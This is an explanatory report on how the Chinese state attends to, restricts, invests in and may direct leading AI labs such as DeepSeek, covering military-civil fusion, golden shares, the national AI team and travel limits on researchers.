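# State and military direction of China's leading AI labs after DeepSeek's rise

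## Military-civil fusion and the ways a state can steer a private AI lab

DeepSeek is a private Chinese company in Hangzhou that trains large language models, the software behind chatbots. It started in 2023 with funding from a hedge fund and chose not to raise outside capital. On 20 January 2025 it released its R1 model, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang the same day. Geopolitechs, a site on Chinese technology policy, noted that he was the only guest from a company that makes such models. Four weeks later he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of leading private companies, according to Fortune (2025). By March, some DeepSeek researchers faced limits on foreign travel and a provincial government was vetting potential investors, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely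 Guarded* (2025).

It is harder to say whether this usually happens to successful Chinese labs. Governments everywhere court successful companies, and inviting a company to a meeting is very different from ordering it to build something for the army. Judging this requires knowing what means the Chinese state already had for drawing private technology into defence, and distinguishing between the different things people call "control".

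Liang studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University before making his career in quantitative trading, in which computer models choose the trades. His fund, High-Flyer, was among China's top four quantitative funds and was last valued at $8 billion, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview he gave in July 2024. He began buying Nvidia processors by the thousand in 2021, before the United States limited their export to China, according to Fortune (2025). High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek published its models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the company's help. Liang told his interviewer that the ban on advanced chips was the problem and that "money has never been the problem for us."

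R1 drew attention partly for how it learned to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical paper, describes a forerunner, R1-Zero, whose reasoning training used no human-written examples. The model produced 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, fixed rules checked the final results and the format, and training favoured the answers that scored above their group's average. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when researchers pooled many answers to each question, well above the average human competitor. R1 itself had extra training to make its reasoning readable, and it performed comparably to o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model. According to a Reuters profile, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, DeepSeek's free assistant, which the company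 said cost a fraction of what rival services did, set off a worldwide fall in technology shares. DeepSeek now counted as a frontier lab, a company whose models come close to the best in the world.

### The policy and its instruments

Military-civil fusion is China's strategy of making civilian companies, universities and technology serve the military, and military technology serve the civilian economy. The strategy is much older than DeepSeek. Deng Xiaoping was already looking for ways to join economic growth to military modernisation in the early 1980s, under the label "civil-military integration", according to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Progress was slow. Through the 1990s and 2000s the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party, kept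 buying mostly from the state-owned arms makers it knew, possibly even where private firms had something better.

The current phrase dates from 2007, when then-president Hu Jintao called for "military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics", according to The Wire China (2024). Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. In March 2016 the Politburo, the Party's leading body, issued guidance on joining economic and defence construction, and in January 2017 it set up a central commission to oversee the work, according to *Legal Analysis of the PRC's Defense Industry in Recent Years*, from the Taiwanese defence institute INDSR. Xi became the commission's chair, as the state news agency Xinhua confirmed in *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017). Every province then got its own commission.

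CNAS read the high-level attention to military-civil fusion as a sign that earlier reforms had stalled, and government papers support that reading. In a science and technology plan for 2016–2020, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), officials complained of weak incentives, a lack of coordination between departments and unclear criteria for moving results between the military and civilian sectors. They also listed successes, including the BeiDou navigation satellites, the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and crewed spaceflight, none of which came from a private company.

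The reformers began with procurement. In 2016 they broke up the General Armaments Department, an opaque and corruption-prone body that had run weapons research and buying, and divided its work among new organisations (Liao and Arostegui, 2026, *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*). The PLA opened official websites for competitive bids, published catalogues of the equipment it wanted and set pricing rules for civilian contractors. The websites are also useful to people studying AI, because procurement notices, the military documents that ask for bids or announce who won a contract, are among the few public traces of what the PLA buys.

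In December 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a guideline under which military and civilian bodies would share laboratories and large test installations, and private companies would find it easier to start supplying weapons and equipment (Hu, 2017, *More military technologies targeted for civilian sector to boost economy*, in the state-run China Daily). The guideline also invited private shareholders into military enterprises, on a principle that Xinhua's *China to allow more private capital in military industry* (2017) described as "being led by the state and operated by the market". Local governments wrote matching plans. Tianjin's plan for intelligent technology, which CSET also translated, promised to open key defence laboratories to private companies "in an orderly way".

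The state can also use investment to steer private labs. CNAS counted more than 35 military-civil fusion investment funds since 2015, with about $68.5 billion in planned capital. It warned against taking that figure at face value because some funds did not spend what they raised and some may have claimed more than they had. The best documented is the 2018 National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund, whose largest shareholders are the Ministry of Finance and two state-owned arms groups. According to The Wire China, it has invested in more than 150 companies.

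A private firm that wants to work on advanced weapons also needs a licence. Only around 1,000 private enterprises held the main certificate in 2016. As of 2021, the rules excluded companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau. A lab with American venture capital therefore cannot qualify for sensitive contracts unless officials make an exception. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

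### A policy that lost its name

China's five-year plan for 2016–2020 mentioned military-civil fusion at least ten times. The plan for 2021–2025 and the outline for 2026–2030, which appeared in March 2026, do not mention it. Xi seems to have last used the phrase in public in 2019, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat.

American pressure is the most likely reason. Senior officials in the first Trump administration made fusion a theme of their speeches, and in November 2020 the administration barred Americans from buying shares in 31 companies that it linked to the strategy. "We made it radioactive," Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told The Wire China. At least 18 listed companies with money from the national fusion fund also disguised its name in their shareholder reports, some by deleting the characters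 for "military-civil fusion" and others by replacing them with asterisks.

There is good evidence that the policy continues. The phrase stayed in the Party's charter after the 2022 revision. Fusion offices in Shandong and Hainan were still operating in 2025, and an appendix to Guangdong's development plan mentions a separate, unpublished fusion plan. The 2026 outline also calls for better channels through which the military can adopt frontier civilian technology. As Liao and Arostegui note, planners now write about merging "new quality productive forces" with "new-type combat capabilities". This is the same idea in newer jargon. Open offices are weaker evidence of results, but they show that specific actions towards specific companies are a better measure of the policy than the number of times the phrase appears.

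### Can the state conscript any company?

Mike Pence, then US vice president, said in 2019 that companies in China must share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said much the same in 2020. Tobin bases the argument on the political system, saying that an American firm can decline defence work, whereas in China the Party stands above the law. Some Chinese laws support this argument. The National Security Law of 2015 gives enterprises "duties and obligations to safeguard national security", the National Intelligence Law imposes similarly loose duties, and the National Defense Law of 1997 provides for action against anyone who refuses defence obligations.

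CNAS examined these laws and found none that makes participation in fusion compulsory. Chinese legal experts complained that the policy lacked a proper legal basis. Legislators introduced a draft fusion law in 2018, but it was still unpublished by January 2026. *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* (Descamps, 2026) similarly argues that fusion now creates legal pathways to civilian capabilities but does not make their transfer automatic.

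The low rate of participation in defence work is also evidence against mass conscription of private firms. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2% of private high-tech enterprises did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. Ten state-owned conglomerates dominate the arms industry, and their heads rank just below ministers. Private firms face slow licensing, strict secrecy rules and weak protection for their inventions, and they can usually earn more from civilian customers. *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (2021) treats this as an example of China's difficulty in bringing market forces into its state sector. Companies have also resisted official requests for data. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it stalled, then handed over paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank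 data for a credit-scoring scheme.

The participation figures are dated because they stop in 2019, before large language models mattered to militaries. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a US congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of China's strategy, and stressed its seriousness more than the CNAS brief she had co-written two years earlier. CSET found that newer private vendors won a substantial share of the AI work in PLA contract notices from 2023 and 2024, behind the leading state groups, but it could not say whether fusion policy was the cause.

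The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. CNAS accepts that the party-state can make a company hand over a given technology, with or without a law, but doubts whether force can produce thousands of suppliers who cooperate willingly, year after year, on complicated weapons. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies less to frontier AI labs. There are few of them, senior officials know their founders, and most of a lab's value lies in one model and in the people who could build the next. Selective pressure works best on such targets. Open weights also remove most of the obstacles on the sceptics' list, because the PLA needs no licence, contract or secrecy agreement with a lab whose model it can download.

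### A scale of state influence

"State control" can mean anything from a meeting with the premier to a weapons contract. The cases since January 2025 fall into six levels.

| Level | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Leaders invite, praise or visit the lab | State media and guest lists |
| Restriction | The state forbids the lab something, such as foreign travel, foreign investors or exports | A published rule or order; failing that, accounts from insiders |
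| Ownership | State bodies buy shares in the lab | Company registry filings |
| Direction | The state decides what the lab builds, with what or for whom | A written instruction; more often, accounts from insiders |
| Military use without the lab's help | The PLA or its suppliers run the lab's open weights | Procurement notices and military research papers |
| Work for the military | The lab itself builds, adapts or maintains something for the PLA | A contract that names the lab, or a government's statement that such work exists |

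The levels are only roughly in order of seriousness, and a lab can reach one without passing through another. The military can use a lab's open weights even if the lab has no dealings with the state. A PLA unit's use of a DeepSeek model shows that the model is useful and free to download, but it isn't evidence that Liang's company agreed to the use or knew about it.

Restriction is also easy to confuse with direction. A ban on travel to California limits a researcher's movements without changing the research agenda, while an instruction to train the next model on a particular chip directs the work itself. It can be unclear who imposed a restriction, since an executive who expects officials to object may well act before they ask. In the first reports about DeepSeek, company executives limited travel. When similar limits spread to other firms in 2026, employers sometimes presented them as company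 policy and sometimes as government guidance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

Buying shares in a lab does not always give the state votes. State capital reportedly made up 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round in 2026, but Liang kept control of the company, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

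The evidence is better for some levels of state involvement than for others. Registry filings and procurement notices show fairly well who owns a lab and what the state has bought from it. Restriction and direction mostly leave no public document, so outsiders know about them from anonymous sources, and such claims deserve less confidence even when several reporters agree. Inference from circumstance is weaker still, such as concluding from Liang's seat at a symposium that officials now shape his research.

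### Four explanations of tighter control

If officials tighten controls on a lab, one possible reason is that the lab has succeeded and they want to protect something valuable. In that case, controls should come soon after a breakthrough, be strictest for the labs with the best models, leave mediocre labs alone, and ease when a lab falls behind. DeepSeek's early months fit this explanation well, but they are weak evidence for it because they are only one case and several other things were happening in January 2025.

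Rivalry with the United States is one possible explanation for the state's controls on AI labs. If rivalry drives the controls, they should follow American moves and focus on the ways knowledge could leave China or pressure could enter it, such as trips to the United States, American investors, foreign buyers and imported chips. A company with sensitive technology would face these controls even if its models were second-rate. The history of military-civil fusion makes this explanation plausible, since American pressure had already led Chinese leaders to drop one of their slogans.

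Alternatively, DeepSeek's treatment may have little to do with AI and be part of a wider tightening of state control over private business. In 2020 the authorities stopped the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and began what Fortune (2025) describes as a yearslong campaign to tighten state control over the economy. Under Xi the Party has also extended its control through committees inside technology companies and through financing that depends on serving Party goals. If this explanation is right, similar controls should appear in industries without frontier models, predate R1 and be unrelated to how good a lab is. The timing fits poorly, however, because the authorities had softened their approach to private business by early 2025 as the economy slowed. A tightening confined to AI labs would therefore count against this explanation.

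The last explanation is that labs need help from the state. Training frontier models takes enormous sums and scarce chips, and the state can supply or steer both. On this view, the state gains influence as a condition of its help, which the lab has often requested. Its influence should be greatest where the need is greatest, and a lab with a rich parent company should be able to avoid it. DeepSeek is a good test because Liang said in 2024 that he was short of chips, not money. Two years later, his company took nearly $16 billion in a round that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Need could explain why a lab accepts state shareholders or a domestic chip, but it does much less to explain why anyone would collect its engineers' passports.

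More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Success and rivalry are especially hard to separate, because officials care about a Chinese lab's success largely as success against American labs. The most informative cases are therefore the unusual ones in which one of the two is absent. Controls on a company with no leading model of its own would be evidence against success as the cause, and a restriction with no foreign connection would be evidence against rivalry.

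## China's official AI champions, and how Beijing received DeepSeek

Chinese officials had been picking AI champions for seven years when DeepSeek released R1, and DeepSeek was not among them. At a meeting on 15 November 2017 to launch the national AI plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to build "open innovation platforms", each in a different field, according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from the American trade group USITO. *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'*, a South China Morning Post article by Meng and Dai, described the four as national champions. They are now usually known as the national AI team.

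The ministry added SenseTime in 2018 and expanded the list to 15 companies in August 2019, according to *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), an analysis by Stanford University's DigiChina project. EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* lists the ten newcomers and their fields.

| Company | Field | Year named |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Autonomous driving | 2017 |
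| Alibaba | Smart cities | 2017 |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | 2017 |
| iFlytek | Speech | 2017 |
| SenseTime | Smart vision | 2018 |
| Yitu | Vision computing | 2019 |
| MiningLamp | Marketing | 2019 |
| Huawei | Basic software and hardware | 2019 |
| Ping An | Inclusive finance | 2019 |
| Hikvision | Video sensing | 2019 |
| JD.com | Supply chains | 2019 |
| Megvii | Image sensing | 2019 |
| Qihoo 360 | Cybersecurity | 2019 |
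| TAL | Education | 2019 |
| Xiaomi | Smart homes | 2019 |

The Ministry of Science and Technology published the terms for running a platform in its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019). A company applied by proposing a field, and a panel of experts, some from companies that already ran platforms, judged the application. A winner had to publish standard test datasets and offer models and software that smaller firms could build on. It had to commit its own money and staff, because the ministry expected companies to pay most of the cost. It also had to submit an annual report through its provincial government.

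In return, the companies got access that only the state could grant. Baidu got places to test self-driving cars, Alibaba got access to city infrastructure, and Tencent got access to public medical data. iFlytek worked with the courts and SenseTime with surveillance systems. The companies also gained influence over technical standards, since other firms would be building on their interfaces. Officials had traditionally reserved partnerships involving sensitive information for state-owned enterprises, so opening them to private companies was a significant change. DigiChina nevertheless thought the companies would probably have built such platforms without a central plan.

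The ministry's rules allow it to close a platform if the company can no longer carry out its duties or if the platform has "a negative effect on society". The second ground is vague enough to give officials wide discretion, but the rules are narrower than CSET suggested in the introduction to its translation, which said the ministry could shut down any platform at any time and for any reason. Closing Baidu's driving platform would also be a much more limited intervention than telling Baidu what to build. The rules give the state no general right to command the companies, and they don't mention the military. As a form of state influence, membership of the national AI team amounts to attention and some practical help, with a few obligations.

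By 2025 the list was a poor guide to who made China's best models. Alibaba was on it for smart cities, not for the Qwen language models that made it a frontier lab. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, were absent, but none of the three existed in August 2019, so officials could not have chosen them then. The companies officials did choose had years of official favour, far more money and far more data, and most of them still fell behind. Baidu announced China's first rival to ChatGPT in March 2023. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said the same year that China would never recreate OpenAI's success and that Chinese firms should concentrate on applying existing models, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. By February 2025 Baidu and Tencent were both offering customers DeepSeek's model alongside their own, as Gordon (2025)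 reported for Fortune in *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*.

One reason is that the planners had a different technology in mind. Chinese leaders in 2017 understood AI mainly through applications such as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. No champion on the list had language models as its field. DeepSeek therefore reached the frontier without the ministry's title or the duties that came with it.

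### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Official AI champion status did not protect companies from regulators. Alibaba had been on the national AI team for three years when regulators took action against it.

In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, gave a speech criticising China's financial regulators for stifling innovation. Within ten days they stopped what would have been the largest share offering on record, by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Later in November the authorities summoned 27 internet companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, and lectured them about monopolistic practices and counterfeit goods, according to Lilian Zhang's *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*. In April 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.7 billion). *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) recounts that Didi went ahead with a New York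 listing that June, and that a year later the internet regulator fined it 8 billion yuan and accused it of "feigning compliance while acting in opposition". Observers saw a fine of nearly $1 billion on Ant in July 2023 as the end of the campaign.

Some of this was ordinary regulation, though it was unusually abrupt. JD.com had complained since 2015 that Alibaba forced merchants to sell only on its own sites, and the central bank had reason to worry about a huge lender that did not follow the rules for banks. American and European regulators were pursuing their own technology companies over similar issues.

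The crackdown gives some support to the idea that success brings control, because the authorities targeted very powerful companies. But Ant and Alibaba had hundreds of millions of users and a hold over credit, shopping and news, and officials wanted to reduce that power. The quality of the companies' technology had little to do with it. A small lab that gives its models away does not threaten the Party in the same way, so the treatment of Ant is weak evidence about what officials would want from DeepSeek.

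The Carnegie Endowment sees a broader cycle in which China's leadership tightens control when it believes the country is technologically strong and loosens it when the country seems to be behind. During the crackdown, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so the leadership thought China could withstand the damage. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as the Chinese economy was slowing. In April 2023 the internet regulator drafted rules that would have required AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied against the draft, and the final rules in July were milder, though still burdensome.

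If this account is right, DeepSeek's success should lead to tighter control of the whole sector, including labs that have achieved little. But the pattern is based on only one full cycle, in which technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together. In 2025 they diverged for the first time since 2017, as confidence rose after R1 while the economy remained weak. It is unclear from the cycle which of the two would matter more.

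### Golden shares

By early 2023 the authorities were relying less on fines and more on small shareholdings known as golden shares. A golden share is usually 1% of a company's most important Chinese subsidiary and gives the state special rights over certain decisions. Officials call them "special management shares" and have used them since 2015, mostly at private news and content companies. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation.

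The best-documented case is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because the reporters obtained the documents setting out the arrangement. In April 2021 three state groups together paid a token 2 million yuan, less than $350,000, for 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary. The groups gained the right to nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors, and the seat went to Wu Shugang, a Party official who had supervised online commentary at the internet regulator. Wu has a vote on business strategy, mergers, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but the bylaws require his approval to appoint or dismiss the editor in chief, as Chinese internet companies call their head censor. Wu can also chair the subsidiary's content safety committee or choose who does.

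Other companies followed. In 2022 a state-owned Beijing broadcaster took 1% of the main Chinese company behind Kuaishou, a short-video service. Chinese business records confirm that a fund under the internet regulator acquired 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. Two people involved told the reporters that the purpose was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. Companies evidently had some say in which state body took the shares. Tencent was negotiating a similar deal at the time and wanted its shares to go to a government body in Shenzhen, its home city, instead of the fund in Beijing.

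Golden shares were created to control what the public reads and watches. ByteDance's documents give the state's director a say in strategy, but the powers reserved to him alone concern content. The rights attached to many of the other stakes are unknown. ByteDance's case shows that a 1% stake can carry a veto if the bylaws provide one. The size of a state shareholding, including the national AI fund's later stake in DeepSeek, is therefore a poor measure of the state's power unless the terms of the company's charter are also known.

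### What each side learned

The crackdown hurt the state as well as the companies, which lost more than $1 trillion in market value. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, interviewed in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, found few if any positive outcomes. Investors lost confidence and put much less money into consumer technology, and the dominant companies became more entrenched. Officials did not publish their own assessment, but their behaviour suggests they had noticed the damage.

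They also had gentler ways to steer companies. In July 2025 Shanghai's government announced 6 billion yuan in vouchers that cover up to the full cost of renting computing power. Nye and Sun note that the eligible fields, such as AI chips, robots and brain-computer interfaces, match the central government's priorities. The vouchers give a start-up that needs processors a strong reason to move its research towards one of these fields without being ordered to. In 2019, by contrast, the ministry handed out titles and left companies to find most of the money.

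Nye and Sun argue that the lesson for companies was "proactive alignment," meaning that they should adopt the state's priorities before being told to. Their main example among the older firms is Alibaba, which announced a week after Xi's February 2025 symposium with entrepreneurs that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The timing is suggestive, but Alibaba had a good commercial reason for the spending well before Xi spoke, since by September 2025 its sales of AI products had grown at triple-digit rates for nine straight quarters.

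Nye and Sun call DeepSeek "policy-native", meaning that its founder built it to suit the state from the start. They point out that it took no foreign venture capital and that High-Flyer stockpiled about 10,000 advanced chips before the American export controls. High-Flyer also announced its turn towards artificial general intelligence in April 2023, as public hostility to computerised trading was growing. Ten months later the stock exchanges publicly censured a leading quantitative fund.

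Most of this has a simpler explanation. High-Flyer could pay for the research itself and did not need foreign investors. The chips it stockpiled were American, so they are weak evidence of loyalty to a policy of self-reliance. Liang described open release as "a cultural practice" that brings a company soft power, according to Business Recorder. Officials seem to have followed the lab on open release. Nye and Sun themselves observe that DeepSeek's permissive licence went well beyond anything in official policy, and that the government announced direct support for open-source AI communities only in March 2026.

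"Proactive alignment" is a loose concept because almost anything a successful company does can count as an example if the state likes it. The idea still has some merit, since a founder who watched Ant lose its listing can guess what officials would dislike without a written order. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a founder is guessing correctly or following orders.

### Two meetings and a rush to install

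Liang appeared before Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Officials must have invited him earlier, so the invitation can't have been a reward for R1's success. The premier was collecting comments on a draft of the government's annual work report. Liang was one of nine speakers, along with two bank executives, a champion gymnast and the deputy director of the National Library, according to the official account that Geopolitechs translated.

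It was not unusual for the premier to hear from an AI company. Robin Li of Baidu had spoken at a similar symposium the year before, and Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, was a guest in January 2026, ten days after his company listed its shares in Hong Kong. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* counts Yan as the second guest from a company built around large models, which leaves out Baidu. Nye and Sun treat Liang's invitation as confirming a change in his political status that success in trading could never have brought him. They may be right, since quantitative traders were out of favour, but the guest list shows only that officials had noticed DeepSeek before most of the world did.

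Xi's symposium on 17 February was a bigger occasion. It was the first high-level meeting on the private economy since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). Liang and Jack Ma both sat in the front row, according to footage described in Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. Chinese commentators drew up seating charts to work out which companies were most in favour.

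Liang did not speak, however. The six entrepreneurs who did came from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural group New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and Xiaomi. Xinhua's long official account, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), names neither Liang nor DeepSeek. A social media account belonging to the state broadcaster confirmed that he was there, according to *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*, a report in Hong Kong's The Standard.

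Xi promised private companies fair competition, easier financing and an effort to stop arbitrary fines and inspections. He asked entrepreneurs to serve the country and promote common prosperity, and warned that no illegal activity would escape punishment. Xinhua's account contains nothing about AI or defence. Analysts told the press that the meeting was a "symbolic" end to the crackdown, and Gordon noted that it came amid weak consumer spending and new American tariffs. Xi most likely wanted to reassure private business in general during a trade war, and Liang was probably there as one of its recent successes.

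China's leaders encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and public bodies and companies across the country deployed DeepSeek's models during 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) gives some examples. A senior engineer at the state-owned aircraft group AVIC said in May that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. Police forces tried using it to combine case data, write incident reports and analyse surveillance video. Most of the police projects were still pilots in October 2025, and officers mainly used the model to draft documents.

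None of these users needed an agreement with DeepSeek. Some of the enthusiasm may have been political, since installing a model from a company whose founder had just met Xi was an easy way for a local official to show support for the leadership's priorities. The spread of DeepSeek's models shows how popular the company had become with officials, but it is weak evidence that they were directing its work.

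### The "national treasure" label

In March 2025, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information wrote that DeepSeek's sudden fame had earned it "a status akin to national treasure in China". This was their own description, and they did not attribute it to any official. It introduced their account of the new limits on staff travel and the screening of investors. The article's headline dropped the qualifier "akin to" and called DeepSeek "a National Treasure in China".

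Other outlets dropped the rest of the caution. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, in a story based largely on The Information's reporting, wrote that Xi's administration "has even labelled DeepSeek a 'national treasure'", but named no official, document or speech. This wording presents two journalists' comparison as an act of the Chinese government, and so makes it look like proof that the state had formally claimed the company.

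DeepSeek has no known official designation as an AI champion. The official accounts of the meetings with Li and Xi give it no special title, and it was not among the 15 companies on the science ministry's list. In October 2026, after the US government ordered its agencies to stop using DeepSeek's tools, a foreign ministry spokeswoman promised to protect the "legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies". That would have been a natural moment to mention a special status, but Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) called DeepSeek a "Chinese startup".

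NDTV's claim was about a label, "national treasure", which someone must have applied. The national AI team is an example of an actual designation in China. Its name is also informal and does not appear in the ministry's 2019 rules, but the selection process includes an application form, a panel of experts and a public announcement of the winners. Nothing similar has surfaced for "national treasure", though officials could keep an unpublished list of companies that deserve special protection, and outsiders might not hear of it. The Information based its report of restrictions on five people with knowledge of the company or the situation, and their accounts do not depend on the phrase.

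## Travel limits on DeepSeek staff and their spread to other companies

In early 2025 Chinese officials were advising AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. By autumn 2026 some researchers and executives, and some of their spouses and children, reportedly needed official permission for any trip abroad. Most of the evidence comes from three news organisations citing anonymous sources, except for a regulation that the State Council published in July 2026.

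| Date | Published by | Evidence | Limit | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Wall Street Journal | Unnamed people | Advice to avoid the US and its allies, and a duty to report trips | Chinese authorities |
| March 2025 | The Information | Three unnamed people familiar with the company | Some DeepSeek researchers may not travel abroad freely | Company executives |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg | Unnamed people | Selected AI staff at private firms need approval to go abroad | Government agencies |
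| July 2026 | State Council | Published regulation | Exit bans for people who break technology-export rules | The commerce ministry and other central departments |
| September 2026 | Bloomberg | Unnamed people | Some executives' spouses and children need approval too | Government agencies |

### Advice to avoid the United States

On 28 February 2025, less than six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, a Reuters summary of the story). Executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, were told to visit the US or its allies only if absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell officials what they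 had done and whom they had met.

Nover (2025) stressed in the newsletter GZERO AI that there was no official ban. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. Founders could in principle ignore the advice and fly, but few would want to explain every meeting to officials whose goodwill their company needs.

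Liang Wenfeng declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, according to the Journal, though he may have had reasons of his own. The Journal also reported that the founder of another major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. The second case is more informative because it predates R1 and involves a different company.

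Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They feared that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request during the first Trump administration. They also worried that American companies might acquire valuable technology, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

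Fear of detention explains the advice to avoid the United States and its allies, but it explains the later limit on travel to every country much less well. Concern about leaks and job offers explains that limit better, since a researcher can meet a foreign recruiter anywhere.

### Passports at DeepSeek

About two weeks after the Journal's story, The Information reported a stricter limit. DeepSeek had taken the passports of some key employees to prevent leaks of information "that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets", according to a summary of the article in The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*.

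Employees hand over their passports to their employer and have to ask for them back before any trip. The employer can stop a trip by keeping the passport, without a court order or help from the border police. Because no official has formally refused anything, the employee has no official decision to appeal.

The sources mention both trade secrets and state secrets. Any lab has a commercial reason to protect its trade secrets, since a rival could hire the people who know how its next model works, but state secrets are the government's concern. The sources' wording is therefore consistent with a cautious employer, a government order, or an employer who expected an order and acted first.

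DeepSeek publishes its models and technical papers, but open weights don't reveal the training data, the failed experiments or the plans for the next model, and researchers know much of this. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees and its parent, High-Flyer, had about 200, according to The Decoder, so a few departures could have hurt DeepSeek badly. The number of employees who gave up their passports is unknown.

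News outlets soon disagreed about who had given the order. The Information said it came from company executives. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opened by attributing it to the Chinese government, but said two sentences later that High-Flyer had confiscated the passports. The Decoder wrote that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities were responsible.

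Liang founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, so it matters little which of them imposed the travel limit. It matters much more whether the limit came from the company or the state. The Information's wording deserves the most weight on this question, since the other outlets were summarising its story, and it suggests that executives imposed the limit. Officials in the same province were already warning AI companies about travel, so it is plausible that the executives were acting on a government order, but this is an inference from timing.

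Some later articles also put these events in the wrong year. In May 2026 The Next Web wrote that the controls had begun at DeepSeek "earlier this year", in March, shortly after R1. R1 came out in January 2025, so the correct date is March 2025. The copy of The Verge's item in The Verge Today has "Latest Updates 2026" in its page title, although the text describes R1 as a release from earlier the same year. More than a year passed between the two reports, but the wrong date makes the limits seem to have spread from DeepSeek to the rest of the industry within about two months.

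### Government approval at private companies

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to restrict foreign travel by top AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The affected start-up founders, researchers and executives needed approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad, according to Bloomberg's text, carried by ThePrint in *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg did not name the agencies or say how many sources it had. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026).

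The reporting is much clearer about who imposed this limit than it was in the DeepSeek story. Bloomberg's sources said that the state had imposed it and had told individuals that it applied to them. Some private-sector engineers already had to report foreign trips to the authorities, but they had not necessarily needed permission. Requiring approval is a significant change because it lets officials refuse a trip.

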